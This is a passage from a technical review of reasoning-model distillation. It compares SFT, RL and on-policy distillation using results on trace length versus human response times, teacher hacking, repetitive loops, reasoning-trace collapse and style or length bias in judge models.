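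The comparison needs an outside measure of how much thought each problem takes. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia et al., 2025) used the time people took to answer. Over seven tasks, the correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces and human response times averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across tasks, according to figures quoted in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026). *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation* (Davidson, 2025) found a similar relation for three frontier models judging online posts. R1 learned to write long traces through RL, so these results leave open whether a student trained on R1's text would show the same pattern.

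### Fourteen models on six tasks

Hu, Peng and colleagues, who gave distilled students the cargo-cult label, tested this directly. They used 14 models: R1, DeepSeek-V3 (a chat model from the same developer), the six students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and six instruction-tuned models matching the students in family and size. Each model answered 448 problems for which human response times were available. The problems were sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, questions about whether statements are consistent, chains of relations (such as who is taller than whom), and everyday judgements about causes.

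Within each task, the researchers correlated the logarithm of a model's trace length with the logarithm of the time people took, then averaged the correlations over tasks. They also compared each model's pattern of effort with R1's and with people's, after rescaling the lengths within each task so that the comparison reflected only which problems got longer traces than others.

| | Average correlation with human times | Pattern of effort compared with people's | Pattern of effort compared with R1's |
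|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | 0.52 | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Six comparison models | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The students had learned how much R1 writes. Their average length relative to R1's was close to 1, and the overall spread of their lengths was similar too. But they did not write long traces on the same problems as R1. Their correlation with R1's pattern was 0.32, no better than that of models DeepSeek had never trained on R1's traces. (It was slightly worse, but the difference could be chance.)

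According to Hu and colleagues, the students write answers about 2.44 times as long as their earlier ones, however hard the problem. They describe this as a fixed "verbosity multiplier" and attribute it to SFT weighting all tokens equally. They attribute the teacher's human-like pattern to RL.

### Problems with the multiplier

To get the figure of 2.44, the researchers first divided each model's average length by its accuracy, which gives the number of tokens per correct answer. They then fitted a line through the origin to six points, one for each student and its comparison model, and took the slope. Because each point averages over all problems, the slope doesn't show which problems got the extra tokens. Suppose a comparison model and two students are equally accurate, and the comparison model writes 100 tokens on an easy problem and 300 on a hard one. One student writes 244 and 732, and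 the other writes 100 and 876. Both students have a multiplier of 2.44, but the second uses all its extra tokens on the hard problem.

A constant multiplier would also contradict the main result. Multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount, about 0.89, to every logarithm, and adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged. If the students had done this, their answer lengths would correlate with human times at 0.53, the same as the comparison models, instead of 0.34. If the drop is real, the students must have lengthened some answers much more than others, in a pattern that has little to do with how long people take.

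Equal weighting of tokens doesn't explain the drop either. Hu and colleagues point out that the comparison models also went through SFT, and their lengths track human times fairly well. It is also unclear whether RL produces the human-like pattern, since DeepSeek-V3 comes close to R1 without R1's training in long reasoning. In a separate experiment, reported in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) gave 120 people and eight models the beginning and end of a short story and asked which of two events better explained what happened in between. R1's correlation with human times was 0.33 and V3's was 0.20, but the difference was not statistically significant.

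Hu and colleagues also report "negative transfer", meaning that students fell below their own level before distillation. Showing this requires comparing each student with the model it started from, and at least one comparison didn't do that. According to NVIDIA, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, an open replication, started from a variant of the same model. Hu and colleagues compared the student with the instruction-tuned version so that both models in the pair could follow instructions. This is a reasonable control, but the student can't have lost habits that only the instruction-tuned version had.

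The measurements may also favour the comparison models. Hu and colleagues counted the whole answer for comparison models but only the trace for distilled students. A whole answer often restates the problem, and people take longer to read a longer problem. In Arthur's experiment, problem length alone correlated with human times at 0.67, so Arthur removed its effect before comparing models with people. Hu and colleagues describe no such correction, so some of the comparison models' 0.53 may simply reflect longer questions.

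Chance variation in length may also explain part of the gap. Each model answered each problem once, at a temperature of 0, where it always picks its most likely token and can get stuck in repetitive loops. Arthur found that averaging many runs at the developers' recommended temperatures raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. R1 gained only about 0.04, which could be chance. If R1's lengths vary less between runs than those of smaller models, single runs exaggerate its lead over its students. But even if the students' correlation rose in the same proportion as Qwen3-32B's, it would reach only about 0.47, so chance variation probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

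The 0.32 between the students and R1 is similarly hard to interpret because nobody has reported how closely a second run of R1 would match the first. For ordinary chat answers, Gudibande and colleagues did measure how closely two runs of ChatGPT match, and their imitator matched ChatGPT almost as closely. A student can therefore learn from SFT which prompts get long responses.

Most of the problems were too easy to show how poor allocation affects accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter student got every sum, syllogism and consistency question right, and a model that spends too long on such problems wastes computing power without losing marks. Where there was room to improve, the students often did better than the comparison models. They averaged 96.4% against 83.9% on syllogisms, 87.2% against 78.7% on chains of relations, and 90.0% against 85.7% over all six tasks. Some of this may come from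 the different starting points, but one would not expect it if the extra text were only padding.

### Longer traces on harder benchmarks

Li, Cao and colleagues published token counts that point the other way. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the comparison models in the study by Hu and colleagues, and here it really was the starting point. These are its average response lengths before and after training on the intact QwQ-32B-Preview traces, with its reflection words converted to a rate:

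| Benchmark | Score after training | Tokens before | Tokens after | Ratio | Reflection words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.2% | 684 | 3,972 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5% | 728 | 5,037 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.5% | 1,275 | 8,616 | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 825 | 15,902 | 19.3 | 16.4 |

The ratio ranges from 5.8 to 19.3, so training did not lengthen responses by a constant factor. Before training, the model wrote less on AIME than on OlympiadBench, although it solved far fewer AIME problems. After training, its responses got longer as the benchmarks got harder. At this coarse level, SFT seems to have taught the student to adjust its effort to difficulty, which it had hardly done before.

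It might have achieved this without judging difficulty. A student that keeps going until it finds an answer will write more on hard problems, because it fails more often and failed attempts run long. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 problems from two of DeepSeek's distilled students. Wrong responses were longer than right ones to the same problem by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter one. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that wrong traces were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones for distilled models of every size tested.

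But failed attempts can't explain most of the difference in response length between the benchmarks. If every wrong trace were twice as long as every right one, the average AIME response would be about 1.4 times as long as the average MATH500 response, since 60% of answers were wrong on AIME and 11% on MATH500. It was actually four times as long, so the student probably wrote more on AIME even when it succeeded.

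A more serious possibility is that the student only recognised the kind of problem. Its training set included problems from earlier years of AIME and AMC, with traces as long as QwQ needed to solve them. It could have learned to write very long traces for questions that look like AIME questions, without learning to tell a hard AIME problem from an easy one. Benchmark averages can't rule this out. Hu and colleagues compared problems within a task, where such cues help less, which may be one reason their results look so much worse for the students.

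Students, like their teacher, tend to keep writing when they are stuck. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted responses to MATH500 into ten groups by length. R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Its 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy was 91.1% in the third shortest group and 24.4% in the longest. Hard problems produce both long traces and errors, so these results don't show that writing more caused the mistakes. They do mean that even a student that copied R1's policy perfectly could be poor at giving up at the right time.

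### Familiar and unfamiliar mazes

Researchers can measure a maze's difficulty by counting the operations that the A* search algorithm needs to solve it, whereas they have to infer the difficulty of school problems from people's times or models' scores. Valmeekam and colleagues used mazes to test a model that had learned only by imitating A* traces. The rank correlation between the lengths of its traces and those of the true A* traces was 0.98 on new mazes of the type in its training data, but 0.02 on cave-like grids.

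The 0.98 shows that a model can learn from imitation alone to write an amount that suits each problem, so RL isn't necessary for this. But the task makes this easy, because A* stops when it reaches the goal, and a model that copies the steps accurately will stop at about the right place without estimating how hard the maze is. Even on familiar mazes, some traces ran far too long, and the ordinary correlation, which is much more sensitive to extreme values than a rank correlation, was only 0.40.

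The correlation of 0.02 is less informative than it looks, because this model solved none of the cave-like grids. It did not specifically fail to allocate effort there. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar type of maze that the model can sometimes solve, such as the depth-first mazes, but Valmeekam and colleagues give no separate correlation for those. The rank correlation across all five types of maze was 0.41.

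Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the same kind of model on 100 grids with no walls. It found a valid path in only five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. They conclude that the length of a trace depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation the problem requires. The empty grids support this, but distance and difficulty are less distinct than the conclusion suggests, because an open grid is a hard problem for a model that has seen only narrow corridors. The model clearly lacks a way to detect that it is making no progress, and it could not have learned one from the A* traces, since every search in them succeeded.

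### Whether length measures effort

All of these comparisons assume that a longer trace means more work. Letters in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* disputed this in 2026, and Hu and Wang summarise them. Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of gpt-oss-120b and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2, and suggested that models had learned templates for being wordy. Y. Hu argued that the tokens might help the model produce later text without representing its computation. Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike for different reasons, as a bird and a car might. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a regularity in behaviour, not a shared mechanism, and that trace length follows known sources of difficulty.

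Hu and Wang tested the last point on two gpt-oss models at three effort settings. They compared sums that differed in one respect, such as having three numbers instead of two. The harder version got the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slows people down on sums written in digits, but not reliably on sums written in words, and the larger model's trace lengths showed the same difference. A general habit of wordiness would not produce this pattern. Hu and Wang report that the match with human times stayed the same at every effort setting, but this means little because the setting barely changed trace length on arithmetic.

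Length is a rough measure of thinking, even for the teachers. *Reasoning Theater* reports that researchers could read R1's and gpt-oss-120b's final answers from their internal activations long before they appeared in the traces, especially on easy questions that needed only recall. On hard science questions, the models seemed to be working the answer out as they wrote. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a case in which R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to do an addition and then square the result, and a student that learned R1's allocation exactly would do the same.

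Models can match human times and still differ from people in when they stop. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data of de Varda and colleagues. (This is not the Wang who developed TraceForge.) On a set of visual puzzles, both people and reasoning models took longer over the harder ones. But when people attempted the same puzzle, successful attempts were about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas for models the failed attempts were longer. Some people evidently gave up early, while models that were stuck kept writing. Each model had tried each puzzle only once, so the models' result comes from comparing different models on the same puzzle. In a test of relational reasoning, the models' successful attempts were longer when Wang analysed each model separately.

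The dispute over whether models think like people matters less for distillation than for psychology. The time people take on a problem is a useful independent guide to its difficulty, but a student could copy its teacher well without following human times, and it could follow them while still wasting most of its tokens. Studies of distillation should measure whether the student writes more on the problems where longer reasoning improves its answers.

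### An experiment that would decide

One could train a copy of a base model, the student, on a teacher's traces, then test the original, the student and the teacher on problems whose difficulty isn't apparent from their wording or length. The generated arithmetic problems that Puduppully and colleagues used would suit this, because irrelevant quantities can keep the wording and length the same while the number of necessary steps varies. The problems should range from ones the student almost always solves to ones it rarely does. Each model should answer every problem many times, to average out chance and to measure how consistent the teacher's response lengths are across repeated attempts.

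The researchers would then cut each trace at a series of points and make the model answer immediately. The length at which accuracy stops rising is how much reasoning the model needed on that problem. If the student has learned when to think longer, the length it writes should follow the length it needs about as closely as the teacher's does, even among correct answers alone. If it has learned only to write more, its traces will be longer than the original model's, but their length will have little relation to what each problem needed.

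To find out where any such skill came from, the researchers could train a second copy of the base model on traces whose length doesn't track difficulty. The teacher's traces for a given problem vary in length, so the researchers could choose long ones for easy problems and short ones for hard problems until the correlation disappeared. If the student still wrote more on hard problems, it would be responding to its own lack of progress, whereas writing about the same amount on every problem would mean it had copied the lengths in its examples.

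## Does training on the student's own attempts repair what imitation misses?

A student trained by SFT gets no guidance once its own text departs from its teacher's, and nobody tests whether its solutions work. Training on the student's own attempts could fix both problems. In RL, a checker scores each finished attempt. In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores the student's text token by token.

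### How each method assigns credit

Each method raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in some text. They differ in who writes the text and in the weight each token gets:

| Method | Who writes the text | Weight on a token |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | 1 |
| RL | Student | The attempt's reward minus the average reward |
| On-policy distillation | Student | log q − log p |

Here q and p are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the token. A positive weight raises the token's probability and a negative weight lowers it.

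Suppose a student attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives every token in the two right attempts a weight of +0.75 and every token in the six wrong ones −0.25. These weights are crude, because a right attempt may contain a false start and a wrong one may be sound until its last line. But over thousands of attempts, a step that appears more often in successes than in failures becomes more likely, whereas SFT trains the student to imitate every step in its examples, whether or not the step helped.

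On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to language models. In the version that Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) describe in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, the student writes a response y to each prompt x, and the teacher then computes its own next-token probabilities at every position of that response. The loss is the average, over prompts and responses, of

(1/T) · Σₜ KL( q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

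where the dot stands for every possible next token. Apart from who wrote y, this is the loss of ordinary distillation. The training program treats y as fixed when it computes the gradient, which keeps training stable and cheap. Agarwal and colleagues also allow other divergences, including KL(p ‖ q). Many later systems use that one and estimate it from the single token the student wrote, which gives the weight in the table.

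If the student writes "17 × 6 = 112" after assigning "112" a probability of 40%, and the teacher assigns it 1%, the weight on that token is ln(0.01/0.40) ≈ −3.7. Tokens to which both models assign the same probability have a weight of zero. The correction therefore falls on the mistake, whereas RL spreads the penalty over the whole attempt.

However, a negative weight doesn't show the student what to write instead. Song and Zheng explain that it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their existing probability, so a right answer that the student gave very little probability gains very little. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined tokens that were likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student. Their median probability under the student was about 0.02%, and 95.5% of them had less than a 1% chance of appearing in any of the student's four responses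 to a prompt. A student trained directly on these tokens scored 18.3% on mathematics problems, compared with 6.9% for the standard method. Text written by the teacher already contains such tokens, so imitation still exposes the student to them when practice alone rarely would.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on T5, an older family of models, with students of 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. Training on the students' own text produced larger gains than the usual distillation methods: 2.1 times as large in summarising news articles, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in school arithmetic. The smallest student did better when trained on its own text with 5% of the articles than with ordinary distillation on all of them.

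Sriraman and colleagues found the two approaches about equal on GSM8K with an ordinary teacher. One likely reason for the difference is that Agarwal's students were 4 to 38 times smaller than their teacher. A student that can't match its teacher everywhere has more to gain from practising on the text it will write itself. By 2026, according to Yu and colleagues, on-policy distillation had become a standard part of training for open models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

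Both kinds of distillation train the student to match the teacher's behaviour, including its faults. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also added an RL reward for summaries that were consistent with the article. The resulting student wrote more consistent summaries than its teacher.

### Following a changed rule

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of RL with imitation. Its first task is a card game in which the model has to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second task, finding a route through city streets, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right". For both tasks, the prompt stated the rule in force. The researchers also changed what the model saw, by switching the colour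 of the suits or moving to new cities.

They started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, gave it some SFT, and then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal computing power:

| Test | Starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Routes as text, new commands | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
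| Routes as images, new commands | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Routes as images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The rows for new commands show the share of correct steps, so they can't be compared directly with the other rows. RL improved every score, and further SFT lowered every score. RL also made the model better at reading the cards in the images, although the checker scored only its equations. Misread cards lead to wrong equations, so rewarding correct equations also rewards accurate reading. SFT made the reading worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT overfits the reasoning tokens, which far outnumber the tokens that identify the cards.

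The slogan in the title is still broader than the results. The starting model had already been through SFT, and it got 80.8% of the route steps right with commands it had not trained on. Prolonged SFT on a single rule then cut this to 1.3%. Picking among a handful of commands at random should score higher than that, so the model had not merely become worse at navigating. It had probably gone on answering in compass directions, which is a serious failure to follow the prompt but doesn't show that it had lost the ability to navigate.

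RL's gains on the card game were modest, and the model still failed about 85% of the games with new values. The gains also depended on feedback from a checker, which flagged wrong answers so the model could try again. RL improved the score under the new values by half a point with one round of checking and by six points with ten rounds.

RL still needed imitation. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model's rambling responses contained nothing the checker could score. RL also failed when it followed too much SFT, because the model kept applying the training rule.

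Later work disputes how much of the contrast is due to SFT itself. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which also studies models that take images, looks for the cause in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also notes that SFT on a stronger model's outputs can match or beat RL. The students distilled from R1 had done so on competition mathematics, but they were tested on new problems of a familiar kind, not on familiar problems under a new rule. When the training examples all follow one rule, a student can get them right without using the rule stated in the prompt. This is also true of RL on one rule, so it's still unclear why RL did so much less harm.

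### When checking is easier than producing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why reinforcement learning (RL) should help when it adds no information. They study models that learn to summarise from pairs of summaries in which people have marked the better one. A developer can train the summariser directly on these pairs, or use them to train a reward model, which scores summaries, and then use RL to train the summariser on its own scored attempts. The second method uses no human judgements that the first lacks. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions, the most important being that the reward model and the summariser can express the same set of preferences.

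In practice the second route worked better. Both routes used the same starting model, data and optimisation method. For the second, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and training used the ones that the reward model ranked best and worst. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the second route's summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers varied the amount of data.

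Their explanation is that for many tasks a good judge is simpler than a good producer, and so takes fewer examples to learn. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a producer has to choose the right turn in every cell. Training on a simple judge's scores narrows the search to policies that such a judge would rate highly, whereas direct imitation searches all policies, including many that fit the examples but serve no simple purpose.

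This predicts that RL's advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing it, and Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways. First, they cut the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan, and the advantage shrank to about one point. Then they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with one written by a person, and RL gave no advantage. To judge by that standard, a model has to know the reference summary, and if it knows the summary, it can write it out. Scores in the second test could still improve, since another round of direct training raised them slightly. Swamy and colleagues don't report such a check for the two-word summaries, where scores already near their maximum could also explain the result.

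The tests also suggest that the benefit did not come from the quantity of self-written examples, since nearly tripling the prompts made almost no difference. A reward model much smaller than the summariser picked out good summaries about as well as one of the summariser's size, as one would expect if judging summaries is easier than writing them.

Swamy and colleagues doubt the usual argument that RL teaches a model to recover from its mistakes, because a language model can't delete what it has written. That objection is weaker for reasoning models, which can write "wait" and start again. In mathematics, unlike in summarising, the checker also has the right answers, so RL uses information that the student lacks. But a developer who discards traces with wrong answers before SFT uses the same information, though only once. With enough demonstrations, imitation should catch up with RL. The account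 therefore applies best when demonstrations are few and solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

### When a closer match is a worse student

When the teacher also serves as the judge, Goodhart's law applies to the teacher's mistakes. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to measure this. A 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle, served as the ground truth. A teacher of 800 million parameters learned to summarise from 25,000 of the oracle's summaries, which made it a good but imperfect copy. A student of 250 million parameters started with the same training, then learned from the teacher's probabilities on 200,000 articles.

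Tiapkin and colleagues trained the student on the same teacher-written summaries 50 times. On articles kept out of training, its distance from the teacher kept shrinking, while its distance from the oracle shrank at first and then grew. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the measure kept improving after the goal had begun to suffer. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the match with the teacher would have worsened on those articles. They call the effect *teacher hacking*, though the student only matches probabilities and doesn't intend to exploit anything.

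The harm disappeared when either the student or the teacher wrote new summaries for each pass. So in this experiment the remedy was fresh text, and practice on the student's own attempts had no special role. Students trained on fresh text also ended up closer to the teacher than the others, which counts against the simplest explanation, that a student suffers by matching an imperfect teacher too well. The harm came from matching the teacher on a fixed sample. Variety in the articles mattered for the same reason. A student trained on a fifth of the articles, with five summaries of each, matched the teacher about as well as before but ended up further from the oracle. One to three passes did no harm, so developers who make only a few passes through their data may never see the problem.

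Training on the student's own attempts can cause a different failure, repetitive loops. Yu and colleagues found that on-policy distillation raised the share of a student's responses that fell into such loops from 16.8% to 48.4%. One response to a mathematics problem repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The teacher would not have started such a loop, but it scores each token given all the text before it, and after many repetitions another repetition is the most likely continuation. Training was meant to reduce the divergence between teacher and student, and sixteen repetitions cut it by a factor of 63, to almost perfect agreement. When the researchers had the teacher continue from such loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

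Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a run that went well with one that collapsed, on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
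| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training curves looked equally healthy in both runs, but the difference was visible before training in how the teachers scored the untrained students' responses. JustRL-1.5B gave better scores to correct and concise responses, while Qwen3-4B gave better scores to overlong, repetitive ones, even though it almost never writes that way itself. A model's own writing therefore doesn't reliably show how well it will score another model's.

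Most token weights in on-policy distillation are negative, which probably makes repetitive loops more common. If the tokens in a genuine attempt have an average weight of −0.5 and those in a loop have weights near zero, training lowers the probability of the genuine attempt more, so the loop becomes relatively more likely without being rewarded.

Cui and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving out responses that hit the length limit, which raised average accuracy by about three points. Giving the student some SFT first also helped. The collapsed student was a base model that solved almost nothing, so it had few good attempts for the teacher to favour. RL on Chu's base model had failed for much the same reason. Training on a student's own attempts can repair mistakes left by imitation, but the student may need some imitation first for that training to help.

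Most of what the student can learn comes from the places where it disagrees with the teacher, though agreement has some use as a signal. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, training on the 20% of positions where the models differed most gave a score of 14.6%, compared with 7.2% for training on the 60% where they agreed best. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) reports that the run with the highest task success finished with the lowest agreement, though that run had also used about three times as much of the teacher's output as the others.

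### Losing ability to another model's style

Practice has to repair some damage that imitation itself caused. Researchers saw students' mathematics scores fall after training them on other models' everyday chat answers, and in 2026 they considered four explanations for the drop.

The first explanation was that the student imitates a weaker teacher's lack of ability. But students of stronger teachers also got worse, and a line fitted to all the pairs predicts a substantial loss even when teacher and student are equally good. The second was that training on text to which the student assigns low probability pushes its weights in harmful directions. But the improbability of the teacher's text predicted the loss only weakly, and training on lists of numbers, which were even more improbable, did much less harm. The third was that SFT in effect adds noise to the weights. Noise should hurt performance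 in every mode, but the student trained with two modes got worse in only one.

The remaining explanation was that the student had adopted a way of reasoning it was bad at using. Qwen models, for example, normally format their mathematics with LaTeX and headings, but stopped after training on answers from a small Llama model. The losses were largest on problems that need long solutions.

Several experiments support this. The student's performance recovered quickly when its response began with some text it had written before the training. Two Qwen models that can reason before answering kept their ability when researchers trained only their answers, with reasoning switched off, and then tested them with it on. Another experiment included examples of the teacher's answers in the training prompts, so that the student could learn the new style as a response to the prompt, and removed them for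 the test. This method protected the performance of two of the larger students but helped two others less, and examples from a different model protected none.

The researchers admit that each piece of evidence is weak alone. One of their results also shows that "style" is too loose a word. When a student trained on answers it had written in the voice of a pirate, its performance barely dropped except on a test of following instructions. A pirate's voice is surely unfamiliar to the
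 student, so tone can't be causing the harm. The cause is more likely the choice and order of steps, which a model alters little when it changes only its tone.

RL on olympiad problems often restored the student's mathematical ability, but less consistently than a little SFT on its own earlier chat answers, though the researchers think RL would have recovered more with better settings. The chat answers helped even though they came with no reward and contained no relevant mathematics. This may be because a student that has learned to write in an unfamiliar style seldom returns to its old one, so RL has few examples of the old style to reward. SFT on the earlier answers provides those examples directly.

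### Whether the model starts to reason at all

Fine-tuning can also stop a model from reasoning before it answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four open reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no reasoning trace. Reasoning models normally write their trace between two markers, so a developer with such data has to decide whether to keep the markers with nothing between them or leave them out.

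Neither training with empty markers nor training without markers preserved reasoning traces in every model. Llama-R1-8B, one of the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1, wrote a complete trace on 71% of new chemistry questions after training with empty markers and on none after training without markers. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, the figures were 100% and 58%. Olmo-3-7B also kept more of its traces on GSM8K with empty markers, 80% compared with 45%. Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K without markers, but on chemistry it stopped writing traces in both formats. A model's default format was often the worse one.

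On chemistry, the models still learned the task despite the collapse. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B improved to between 50% and 57% as their traces vanished. Since the training answers contained explanations, these models may have moved their reasoning to after the markers. Losing the traces did more harm on GSM8K. With empty markers, Qwen3-8B fell to 80% accuracy, and only 60% of its responses had a complete trace. Those responses were right 98% of the time, which implies that the rest were right about half the time. The difference may partly reflect which problems still prompted a trace, but the model could clearly still reason well when it started to.

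When the training text closes the trace immediately, SFT trains the student to do the same. Twist and colleagues therefore left the empty space out of the loss, so that the student was not penalized for anything it would have written there. This preserved most traces on GSM8K for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, and both models still learned chemistry. Filling the space with traces by GPT-5-mini worked very well for Qwen3-8B and Llama-R1-8B, but it left Olmo-3-7B with complete traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems, because that model often stopped partway through them.

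Most of the measured harm from imitation therefore looks shallow. The ability survives, and a little text, a different prompt or a change to the loss brings it back. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama student didn't fully recover, and no remedy fixed Olmo-3-7B. The training runs were also short and mostly used methods that change few weights, so they can't show that years of heavier training on other models' text would be as easy to undo.

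### Whether practice adds skill or selects it

If practice mostly restores and sharpens what a student could already do, the student should have been able to solve the same problems before training. Yue and colleagues had found that pattern for RL when they gave base models enough attempts. Cui and colleagues looked for it in on-policy distillation, with two teachers and 90 AIME problems. The trained students were far better on the first attempt, but the original caught up as the number of attempts grew to 256. For each problem that only a trained student had solved, the researchers drew another 768 responses from the original and read the solutions by hand, after which no such problems remained.

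They also report that the original solved 73 problems in all, while the trained students solved 65 and 63, but the original had extra attempts on some of the problems. The more important limit is that both teachers were produced by RL on the same model that served as the student. If that RL had only made existing solutions more likely, a student that copied the result perfectly would have shown no new ability either. The experiment gives little evidence about a teacher that knows things its student doesn't, and training collapsed in the one setting that had an outside teacher.

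As with backtracking in Countdown, RL can reward only what the student produces in its own attempts. If a student solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a batch of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing a success that RL can reinforce. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that chance falls to 0.08%, so RL will rarely have anything to reward. A teacher's trace can supply the missing step immediately, which is the best argument for imitating first and practising afterwards.

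But selection can build new skill when it works in stages. Suppose a hard problem needs two unusual steps, each of which the student takes once in 100 attempts. The student will solve the problem once in 10,000 attempts. If RL rewards the first step on easier problems, that step can become routine. The student will then solve the hard problem once in 100 attempts, often enough for RL to reward the second step too. Each update selects something the student has already written, yet the final student reliably solves a problem that the original almost never solved. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 rounds, which leaves little time for such stages to build on one another. In the published comparisons, RL and on-policy distillation mostly select, and how much new skill longer selection can build remains an open question.

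## Which tests can tell copied form from skill?

A test separates form from skill only if a model that has copied the form alone would fail it. Asking readers to rate answers rarely works, because they notice an answer's length, layout and tone at a glance but have to work to check whether its claims are true. The crowd workers who gave high ratings to models trained to imitate ChatGPT had this difficulty. Developers now often use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people, but these models also give higher scores for form.

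### What judges reward

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to 500 questions with those of an early GPT-4. They had the judge give an overall verdict and one on each of five criteria. Averaged over four judge models, the correlation with the overall verdict was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. However, each judge gave both the overall and the style verdicts, so a good overall assessment may have made its style verdict more favorable.

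Their second experiment is better evidence. They took the answers of the highest-scoring model, changed them in one way at a time, and measured how much of the judge's score was lost:

| Change to every answer | Score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, no unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

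Feuer and colleagues introduced the false facts themselves and had GPT-4o-mini make the other changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim. Sarcasm affects a whole answer and a false fact only part of it, so the changes differ in size. The judge may also have missed some of the errors, but a judge that misses errors can't detect a student model that has learned only to sound right. They also found that training one model on pairs of better and worse answers raised its Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its score for world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. They tested only one benchmark scored by judge models, and those models are now old.

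Newer evidence shows that length bias can also favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the right solution 81% of the time when it was the concise one, but only 56% when it was the verbose one. A correction for length raised the lower figure to 76%. An older DeBERTa model had the opposite bias, scoring 50% when the right solution was concise and 84% when it was verbose. After the correction it scored about 46% on both, slightly worse than guessing, so its apparent skill had come from preferring length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) similarly reports that length bias varies between model families, so a correction that suits one judge may not suit another.

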